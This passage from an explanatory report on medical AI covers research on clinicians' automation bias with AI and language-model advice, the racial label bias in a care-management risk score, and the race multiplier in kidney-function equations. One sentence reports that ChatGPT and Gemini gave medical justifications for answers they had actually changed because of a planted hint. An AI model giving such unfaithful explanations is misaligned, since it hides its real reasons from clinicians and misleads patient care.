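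The same study gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the language-model explanations by 17.7, a difference that Digital Health Insights notes was not statistically significant. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, while Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* says more cautiously that the effect of wrong advice fades "sharply, though not completely" with training. Because these doctors were rarely right without AI, wrong advice could change few correct answers, so this result can't show that doctors would resist bad advice on diseases they usually recognise.

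A study of used-car pricing found much the same pattern as among the laypeople. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged prices with advice from an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Explanations made people follow correct advice more often, but didn't help them overrule wrong advice. Some participants also saw separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. When these matched, people trusted the advice more, although the AI was set to be right 75% of the time either way. A doctor could make the same mistake with a system that reads both a scan and a patient's notes.

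### Language models and automation bias

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a more favourable result. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone. The other groups received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

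Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but their figures for wrong advice don't support this well. Radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning, and between 25.0% and 30.6% when it came without. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it did not (75%). The advantage of reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared when the researchers kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though that excluded cases where the choice of format might have mattered most.

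Radiologists were clearly worse at catching errors with the list of five diagnoses. When the first entry was wrong, they adopted it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of diagnoses that aren't on it. Doctors routinely draw up such lists themselves, so a familiar format doesn't guarantee good decisions.

Training clinicians in the limits of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using and checking AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning,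 compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14.0 points after adjustment.

If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. But nobody in the trial worked without ChatGPT, so the trial didn't measure how much worse the doctors did than they would have alone. Some of the gap may reflect good advice that one group never received.

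An experiment with mammograms compared how the same doctors did with right and wrong suggestions, though it also lacked readings made without advice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

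### Why the results differ

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. The type of explanation seems to account for some of this variation. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations based on similar cases or named medical concepts were associated with better decisions in several of them. Heat maps and similar methods more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system, and their effects on decisions were less clear. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues call this evidence fragile, and at least one study conflicts with it. In a radiography experiment by Prinster and colleagues,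 described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), explanations that marked features of the patient's own image improved accuracy more than comparisons with typical examples.

How much work it takes to check an explanation may better predict whether clinicians catch a model's mistakes. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the advice easier than accepting it. A nurse can check a sepsis alert that cites low blood pressure by looking at the monitor, but a radiologist given a heat map that highlights half a lung has to read the whole image again to find out whether the model was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify.

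Checking an explanation also works only if the error appears in it. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, clinicians used several kinds of explanation for a system that judges how far a cancer has spread. One kind let them check whether the system had found the right lesions, but not how it had used those lesions to assign a stage. Explanations from language models can hide errors more completely. ChatGPT and Gemini, for example, gave medical reasons for answers they had changed because of a planted hint. Clinicians can also miss an error that is visible, as they did with the age-biased pneumonia model.

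Experience helps clinicians resist wrong advice, but not reliably. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists resisted it better than beginners did, but still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice. Less experienced clinicians often have more to gain from correct advice, as the title of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* indicates. But in 2025, Chanda and colleagues found that dermatologists' years of experience made no difference to how much the explanations helped them.

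There is less evidence about time pressure. *MDEF-AI* cites a risk analysis that lists time pressure and high system accuracy as causes of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes for six cases, so people can follow bad advice without being especially rushed. High accuracy is harder to remove. In the experiments, up to half of the advice was wrong, but a good hospital tool errs much less often, and clinicians who have seen it succeed hundreds of times may be less prepared for the next error.

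### Alternatives to explanation

A system can show how likely its advice is to be wrong, instead of explaining the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors with AI training, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. The researchers planted errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

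Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The evidence that the cues reduce automation bias is stronger than the Michigan trial's evidence for heat maps, though the two trials used different tasks and we can't tell from the second which cue worked. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to detect. If all the models had learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light could be green when the advice was wrong.

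A model's uncertainty can also be used to choose which cases to leave to doctors. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* examined X-rays for acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The model was more accurate on easy X-rays and the physicians on difficult ones. When the model read each X-ray first and physicians read those it was uncertain about, the results were better than when either worked alone. But doctors don't review the cases in which the model is confident, so they can't catch its errors there.

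Warning doctors that a patient falls outside the population on which developers tested the model would address a different problem. For example, it could have alerted them to the pneumonia model's missing data on normal heart rates. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that systems give no answer for unsupported inputs. In an experiment it describes, twenty operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, and the model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. That supports checking the inputs, but it doesn't show that doctors heed such warnings or that patients benefit. Such a warning also wouldn't have helped with the age-biased model if its training data had included plenty of people over 80.

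Clinicians can protect their own judgement by making a diagnosis before they see the model's. In the 2025 dermatology study by Xu and colleagues, both laypeople and doctors did worse on cases the model got wrong if they saw its advice before making their own diagnosis. However, Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors received them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Early advice apparently has more influence whether it is right or wrong, so the better order depends on how often the model errs and how serious its errors are. Interfaces that force people to think before accepting advice have reduced over-reliance in other experiments, though people found them harder to use.

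The thyroid review recommends storing the clinician's initial decision, the model's result and the final decision. A hospital could then count how often its doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis after seeing the model's result, and how often they corrected a wrong one.

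## How was racial bias found and reduced in a care-management algorithm?

A doctor who checks a model's advice one patient at a time can catch some errors, but not an error that shows up only in averages across thousands of patients. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (*Science*, October 2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that a commercial risk score gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier white patients. The score accurately predicted medical costs, as it was designed to, and did so about equally well for both groups. The bias came from the label, because hospitals used predicted cost to measure how much care people needed.

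### What the score decided

Care-management programmes are for people with several chronic illnesses who need more help than ordinary appointments provide. They offer dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help coordinating treatment. Because these programmes are expensive, health systems use software to choose who gets in. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Ziad Obermeyer, a doctor and researcher at Berkeley, gave a figure of 150 million in an interview for the Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI improve health without perpetuating bias*. He said the company behind the score in the study put its own total at 70 million.

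The study did not name the product. State regulators and newspapers soon identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals.

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All were covered by insurance contracts that made the hospital bear some of the financial risk of their care. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white with no other race or ethnicity. About 71% had commercial insurance and the rest had Medicare.

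The hospital ran the software three times a year. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles went on a list for their primary care doctors, who saw some information from the patients' records and decided whether to enrol them. The remaining patients, slightly more than half, were not considered.

### Equal scores, unequal health

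The software used one year's insurance claims to score patients for the next. The researchers asked whether Black and white patients with the same score had the same outcomes in that next year. For a score R and an outcome Y, they counted the score as unbiased if

average Y among Black patients with score R = average Y among white patients with score R.

This test is a form of calibration within groups, but the outcome Y doesn't have to be the quantity the model predicts. The researchers ran the test with health as the outcome and again with cost.

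Obermeyer and colleagues measured health mainly by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated from earlier trials and long-term studies that the blood pressure and HbA1c differences correspond to differences in death rates of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

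The gap between Black and white patients almost disappeared when the outcome measured was cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the costs were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the score only with cost, the label it was trained to predict, would have found almost nothing wrong.

### How an accurate prediction of cost became biased

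The model was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. Sicker patients have higher spending on average, so spending seemed a reasonable stand-in for need, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, it was $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients.

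Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments, take time off work or arrange childcare. Mistrust of doctors and unequal treatment by doctors may also contribute. The researchers cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

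An invented example shows how such a difference in spending biases the score. Groups A and B are equally sick. Each has 100 patients with one chronic condition, 100 with two, and so on up to five. Hospitals spend $2,000 a year per condition on a patient in group A but only $1,500 on a patient in group B, who gets less care. The model predicts next year's costs perfectly from everyone's past bills.

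| Chronic conditions | Predicted and actual cost, group A | Predicted and actual cost, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |

A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost of at least $6,000 takes 300 patients from group A and 200 from group B. A score of $6,000 means three conditions in group A and four in group B. More generally, if hospitals spend c dollars per condition on a group, then

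conditions = score / c,

so at any given score, patients in group B are 2,000/1,500, or 1.33, times as sick. The model is perfectly calibrated for cost in both groups. Yet all the group B patients with three conditions miss out, while equally sick patients in group A get help.

Suppose the hospital gives the same 500 places to the patients with the most conditions. The 400 patients with four or five conditions all get in, and the 200 patients with three conditions draw lots for the last 100 places. Group B's share rises from 40% to about 50%.

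Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't prevent this bias, because past bills already reflect the difference in care. Trying to make the cost predictions fairer can even worsen it. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, trained their own cost model on artificial records that the *Science* team had released to mimic the real ones. When the model didn't use race, white patients cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race closed the cost gap at the cut-off for referral to a doctor, but widened the gap in chronic conditions.

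The invented groups show how this can happen. A model that used only the number of conditions would predict $1,750 per condition for everyone, so patients in both groups would need four conditions to reach $6,000. An auditor looking only at cost would find the predictions too low for group A and too high for group B. If the developer then added each patient's group as an input, the predictions would become accurate. Patients in group A would now qualify with three conditions, while those in group B would still need four.

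### What the researchers could and could not see

Obermeyer and colleagues had every patient's score, the claims data that went into it, and the patient's later costs, diagnoses and test results. They also knew which outcome the algorithm was trained to predict. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis, and no confidentiality agreement restricted what they could publish. They trained their own comparison models on the hospital's data instead of the national data behind the commercial score. None of the tests they describe required the model's weights.

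In Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it*, Obermeyer and co-authors conclude that an outcome audit can find this kind of bias without the developer revealing its trade secrets. The study supports this for detecting the bias, but explaining it also required knowing the label, which a developer can disclose in one sentence. Users may not know the label. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for hospitals, insurers and regulators, describes a hypothetical team that calls its tool a "risk engine" and can't say what it predicts. The answer is in the developer's promotional materials.

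An interpretable model might not have prevented the problem. If the score had been a published sum of points for diagnoses, medications and past bills, race would not have appeared in it, and every weight would have made sense for predicting cost. Doctors could spot the asthma effect in the pneumonia model because it contradicted what they knew about the disease, but a cost formula might contain nothing so odd. A well-informed reader could still have suspected bias just from knowing that the model predicted cost, since researchers had known for at least two decades that health systems spent less on Black patients with the same needs. Measuring the bias would have required patient records. The case is therefore good evidence for auditing outcomes and disclosing what a model is trained to predict, but weak evidence for requiring interpretable models.

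To find the bias, the researchers needed real patients' scores linked to their race and later health, because the model didn't use race and testing it on made-up records would not have revealed the problem. Outsiders can rarely get such data, and even insurers and hospitals often lack records of race. When race is missing, the playbook suggests estimating it from surnames and addresses, which works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

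Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that audits are hard mainly because data are hard to get. Dandelion, a company he co-founded, planned to let developers run their algorithms on its patient data for free and see the results by group.

### Changing the label

To test whether a different label would help, the researchers trained three models in the same way on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. None used race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

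| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the algorithm to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost almost doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. The group then accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for 41% more of its patients' chronic illness and nearly the same amount of avoidable cost. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies would therefore lose very little by making this change.

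The study's most quoted result, that removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation. The researchers replaced white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The simulation used the illnesses patients actually had in the year the score was meant to predict, which no model could know in advance. The swaps also went in only one direction, so a very sick white patient below the cut-off never gained a place. The retrained model's 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital could achieve.

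After their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. This resolved the concern that the result might be specific to one hospital.

The two teams then tried a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, while keeping the patients, inputs and training method the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. That figure comes from a joint test on the company's data, not from a product that hospitals were using.

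Diagnoses and test results are also imperfect labels because, like the sepsis label, they miss patients whom doctors haven't examined. A model that predicts recorded conditions may therefore still underestimate Black patients' needs, and the true gap in health at equal scores may be larger than the study found. The playbook acknowledges that such measures are biased, though much less so than cost, and recommends checking a score against several of them. Mhasawade and colleagues note that their approach to detecting a biased label requires at least one unbiased measure, and that it is unclear what an auditor should do without one.

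Collecting new data can help reduce bias. One organisation that worked with Obermeyer's team wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes. Developers usually train a model on all patients to find those with high blood sugar results, which in effect treats everyone without a test as healthy. The organisation instead trained its model only on tested people, then used it to find untested people at high risk. It planned to send them home-testing kits. According to the playbook, the model's early results included disproportionate numbers of patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods.

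Changing the label can also improve a model that reads images. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that researchers developed decades ago among white male coal miners in England. Black patients report more pain than white patients with the same grade. Obermeyer and colleagues trained a model on knee X-rays to predict the pain a patient reported rather than the grade a radiologist gave. Obermeyer told the Commonwealth Fund that the model explained pain better than the grades did for everyone, particularly Black patients. The X-rays showed some causes of their pain that the standard scale had missed.

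### The company's reply and other criticisms

Optum called the study's conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The company said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information health systems should use to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise mattered most.

The study had examined whether doctors corrected the bias when they enrolled patients. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced a group that was 18.3% Black, a difference small enough to be due to chance, while choosing those with the worst predicted health among them would have produced 26.9%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected little of the bias, if any. Other hospitals may have relied less on the score, although Obermeyer says his later work found many health systems using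 such scores in much the same way.

UnitedHealth also told the Star Tribune (2019), in *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and central to the researchers' account of the bias. They accept that predicting cost is reasonable if a programme aims to save money. But they cite evidence that care management doesn't reduce overall spending. It prevents some emergencies but increases the use of primary care and help at home, so avoidable cost is a better target than total cost, even for a hospital mainly interested in savings.

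The records included about seven white patients for every Black patient. In *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, a critic of post-hoc explanations who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that this ratio was not a problem because it reflected the data that exist.

A more serious limitation is that the sickest patients may not benefit most from the programme. Some may be too ill for an extra nurse to make much difference, while others with fewer conditions might avoid a crisis with help. The researchers acknowledge that identifying who will benefit requires estimating the programme's effect on each patient, but like the hospitals, they assume that patients with greater needs benefit more. The study shows that a new label would direct help to sicker people, but not how much their health would improve.

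Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, argue for judging an algorithm's fairness by such effects on patients. They warn against simply making selection rates equal across groups. In data from a lung cancer screening trial, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people had a risk above the recommended 2% cut-off for screening. Matching the white rate would mean raising the cut-off for Black people to about 2.6%, which would deny scans to some who would benefit. The new label in the care-management study avoids this mistake because it sets no target for either group, and more Black patients qualify under it because more of them are sick.

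### What changed afterwards

Regulators responded quickly. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, demanding that the company show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the letter called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not the discrimination was intentional. In December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked the agency that runs Medicare, the Federal Trade Commission and five large insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms (Park, 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

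Other companies' tools had the same weakness. A 2016 industry evaluation judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. In October 2020, an investigation by the news site STAT found that several algorithms used across the country disadvantaged low-income Black and Hispanic patients, according to the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Study healthcare software algorithms inadvertently infuse racism into care* (2020).

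Milliman (2020) tested MARA, its competing set of scores, for racial bias with measures similar to those in the *Science* study. MARA doesn't use past cost as an input, but that alone wouldn't prevent label bias, because a model can still learn to predict future cost from diagnoses and prescriptions.

The researchers then looked for the same fault elsewhere. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, describe this fault as harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. Under the playbook, organisations list their algorithms and write down each one's "ideal target", which is what the decision requires, and its "actual target", which is what the algorithm predicts. Clinics, for instance, use models of missed appointments to plan their schedules. The clinics want to know who will choose not to come, but the records also count patients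 who couldn't get there.

The playbook also describes an audit of the Emergency Severity Index, which nearly every US emergency department uses to decide which patients to see first. The index relies partly on how many tests and treatments a nurse expects a patient to need, and patients' race and insurance affect how much care they receive. Emergency doctors and nurses at one hospital listed the critical conditions they most wanted to catch, and the team looked for those conditions in patients' records. The index had caught them much more often in white patients than in Black patients. The audit focused on sensitivity because, as with a sepsis alert, missed cases do the most harm.

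There is much less evidence that the original product changed. In 2019 the researchers said they were working with the manufacturer, without pay, to include a better label in a future version. No public report seems to confirm that hospitals received that version, or to describe how New York's investigation ended. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, more than three years after the study, Obermeyer said many algorithms used for this purpose still had the bias.

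A hospital can check its own score for racial bias with one graph. Following the playbook's instructions, it sorts patients into bands by score, then plots the average number of active chronic conditions in each band, with a separate line for each racial group. If one group's line is consistently higher than another's, its patients have to be sicker to get the same score.

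## Does publishing a medical formula keep bias out of it?

Impact Pro did not use race, and its bias came from using cost as its label. The standard US equation for kidney function did use race, and researchers had published every number in it, so anyone with a calculator could check an estimate. From 1999 until a revision in 2021, successive versions still raised the estimate for every Black patient by a fixed percentage. A higher estimate means healthier kidneys, so a Black patient could qualify for a transplant later than a non-Black patient with the same age, sex and blood test result.

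### The equations

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly means infusing a chemical and tracking how fast the body clears it. Doctors therefore usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published this equation:

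GFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.9929^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black).

C is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. The estimate falls steeply as C rises above κ (0.9 for men, 0.7 for women). Below κ it falls more gently, at a rate that depends on α (−0.411 for men, −0.329 for women). The first bracket is the smaller of C/κ and 1 and the second is the larger, so only one of them affects each patient's estimate. Each year of age lowers the estimate by 0.7%. The last two factors raise it by 1.8% for women and by 15.9% for Black patients. *The Glomerular Filtration Rate* gives a simplified version of an older equation, MDRD, that multiplies the estimate by 1.212 for Black patients.

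The 2021 equation, as *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* gives it, has no term for race:

GFR = 142 × min(C/κ, 1)^α × max(C/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 (if female).

Here α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women, and κ is the same as before.

The result helps determine when a patient's wait for a kidney officially begins. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the US rules, starts counting waiting time for an adult on its list when GFR falls to 20 or below or when dialysis begins, whichever comes first (Howell, 2023, *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*).

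Take a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6. C/κ is 4, so the 2009 equation gives

141 × 4^(−1.209) × 0.9929^50 = 141 × 0.187 × 0.700 = 18.5,

and his waiting time starts. If he is Black, the multiplier lifts the estimate to 21.4 and it does not.

| 50-year-old man | Black | Not Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 estimate at a creatinine level of 3.6 | 21.4 | 18.5 |
| 2021 estimate at a creatinine level of 3.6 | 19.7 | 19.7 |
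| Creatinine level at which the 2009 estimate reaches 20 | 3.81 | 3.37 |
| Creatinine level at which the 2021 estimate reaches 20 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The new equation lets Black men of this age qualify sooner, but it also makes other men qualify slightly later.

### Where the multiplier came from and who objected

In earlier studies, Black participants had more creatinine in their blood on average than other participants with the same measured GFR. An equation fitted only to the other participants would have underestimated Black patients' kidney function, and the multiplier was meant to correct this. It did so in the data behind the 2009 equation, where 2,601 of the 8,254 participants were Black. The original 1999 adjustment had a weaker basis. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) traces it to a false theory about creatinine and studies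 with few Black patients.

Several US organisations began to reconsider the multiplier in 2019, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. Critics argued that race is a social category and that clinics don't record it consistently. A patient with one Black parent could get either of two results, depending on the race in their record. Some hospitals stopped applying the multiplier. In September 2020, Senators Warren, Booker and Wyden and Representative Barbara Lee asked a federal health research agency to review race-based formulas.

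By then the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology had set up a joint task force, which considered 26 ways of estimating GFR, some with race and some without. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists its six criteria:

- whether laboratories could run the test and standardise it
- how easily hospitals could adopt the method
- how diverse the people behind the equation were
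- how well the estimates matched measured GFR
- what would follow for care, research and the tracking of disease
- whether the approach was centred on patients

The task force also heard from patients, clinicians and trainees. In 2021 it told all US laboratories to adopt the new creatinine equation immediately.

### What the change cost in accuracy

CKD-EPI, which had put the multiplier into the 2009 equation, also produced the replacement. It tested the old and new versions on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black. All 4,050 had a directly measured GFR. The table gives the median error and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

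| Equation | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30%, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 without multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine only | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

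The hospitals that had simply dropped the multiplier were using the equation in the second row, which nobody had previously checked against measured GFR. Dropping the multiplier nearly doubled the typical error for Black patients and changed it from too high to too low. Refitting the whole equation, as in the third row, also made the typical estimate for Black patients too low, but the error was about the same size as with the original equation. For everyone else, the typical error grew from 0.5 to 3.9.

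The gap between the groups is therefore wider under the 2021 creatinine equation (7.6) than under the 2009 equation (3.2). Refitting can't close it, because any equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex gives two people with the same values the same estimate. If one group has more creatinine at the same true GFR, its estimates will be lower. CKD-EPI confirmed this by varying the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, which changed each group's error but not the gap between them. The new equation is fairer by the other measure in the table, since the share of estimates within 30% is almost equal in the two groups.

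The last row shows a better solution, which is to also measure cystatin C, another substance that the kidneys filter. Its level differs much less between the groups at a given GFR. Estimates based on both substances came within 30% of measured GFR more often in both groups than estimates from the 2009 equation with its multiplier. But they require a second blood test, which few laboratories ran routinely in 2021.

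These errors are small next to the uncertainty in any single estimate. For a patient with a measured GFR of 20, any estimate from 14 to 26 counts as within 30%. Across a population, however, the errors move many people over the thresholds doctors use for diagnosis. CKD-EPI projected that the 2021 creatinine equation would raise the number of Black adults in the US with chronic kidney disease from 4.56 million to 5.18 million and lower the number of non-Black adults from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. More Black patients would get early treatment, though some would get a diagnosis they didn't need or lose access to drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Some non-Black patients would risk a missed diagnosis or a drug their kidneys can't handle.

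### The case for keeping race

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, objects that the debate overlooked a strength of the old formula, which gave Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR the same treatment recommendations. Williams estimates that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis, compared with the fall of about 3.2 million that CKD-EPI projected.

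Williams has a point about the median error. The 2009 equation was about right for both groups in the data used to build it, and in the later test it still had a smaller gap between them than its creatinine-only replacement. Even its 3.7-point overestimate for Black participants is uncertain. When CKD-EPI adjusted for differences in how the studies had measured GFR, the equation no longer overestimated GFR for Black participants but underestimated it for everyone else, and the gap between the groups stayed the same. Europe's federation of clinical laboratories still supports the 2009 equation without the multiplier, and *CYSTATIN C* notes that this version is more accurate than the 2021 one for people who aren't Black.

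But this is a better argument for measuring cystatin C than for bringing back the multiplier. A multiplier that is right on average can still be wrong for many of the people it covers, and it depends on what a clerk entered under race. Overestimates and underestimates also harm different people. Near the transplant threshold, an estimate that is too high makes the patient lose time on the list, while one that is too low starts the patient's waiting time early, which disadvantages others waiting.

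### Giving back waiting time

The OPTN banned race-based estimates in its own rules from 27 July 2022. That helped new candidates but didn't restore the waiting time others had already lost. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the OPTN's first proposal for restoring it, encouraged hospitals to take part but didn't require it. The final rule, in force from 5 January 2023, made participation compulsory and gave every kidney transplant programme a year to tell its candidates about the correction, recalculate old results for Black candidates, and apply for the waiting time they should have had.

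After six months, Howell counted 6,103 completed corrections, but only 12 of 232 active programmes had certified that they were finished. The largest single correction in that period was 16.4 years. HealthDay (2026) reports that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra time, with a median of 1.7 years and a total of 51,061 years.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues examined whether this led to transplants by comparing transplant rates before and after the rule among 181,314 candidates, 31% of whom were Black. Black candidates' rate immediately rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate for other candidates rose by 0.6, which was not statistically significant. Both rates then fell gradually at the same pace. The sudden rise in only one group is good evidence that the rule worked. During the study, 7,484 of the people who received extra time got a kidney, but this figure is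 less informative because many of them would have got one anyway.

Moving some people up a waiting list moves others down, but a commentary on the study, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, says the findings suggest no harm to people of other races. Hospitals performed 26,835 transplants in the year after the July 2022 ban, up from 24,435 the year before, and this growing supply of kidneys probably reduced the effect. A small loss spread over about 125,000 other candidates would also be hard to detect.

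Deaths among Black candidates fell from 4.99 to 4.42 per 100 patient-years after the ban, but deaths among white candidates fell further, from 6.39 to 5.43, so it is unclear whether the ban contributed to the drop. OPTN (2024) later reported that a Black candidate's chance of a transplant within a year of joining the list had risen by 3.2 percentage points.

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any extra time. Some of the others had no earlier test results to recalculate, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Khazanchi suspects that some hospitals also lacked the staff to search for old laboratory results, which might be in another state. The rule covered only people on the list, so it did not help those who had died waiting or whose doctors had never referred them. The OPTN revised the continuing duties in 2025, and Khazanchi advises Black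 patients who joined the list more recently to ask whether they qualify.

### Lung tests and other formulas

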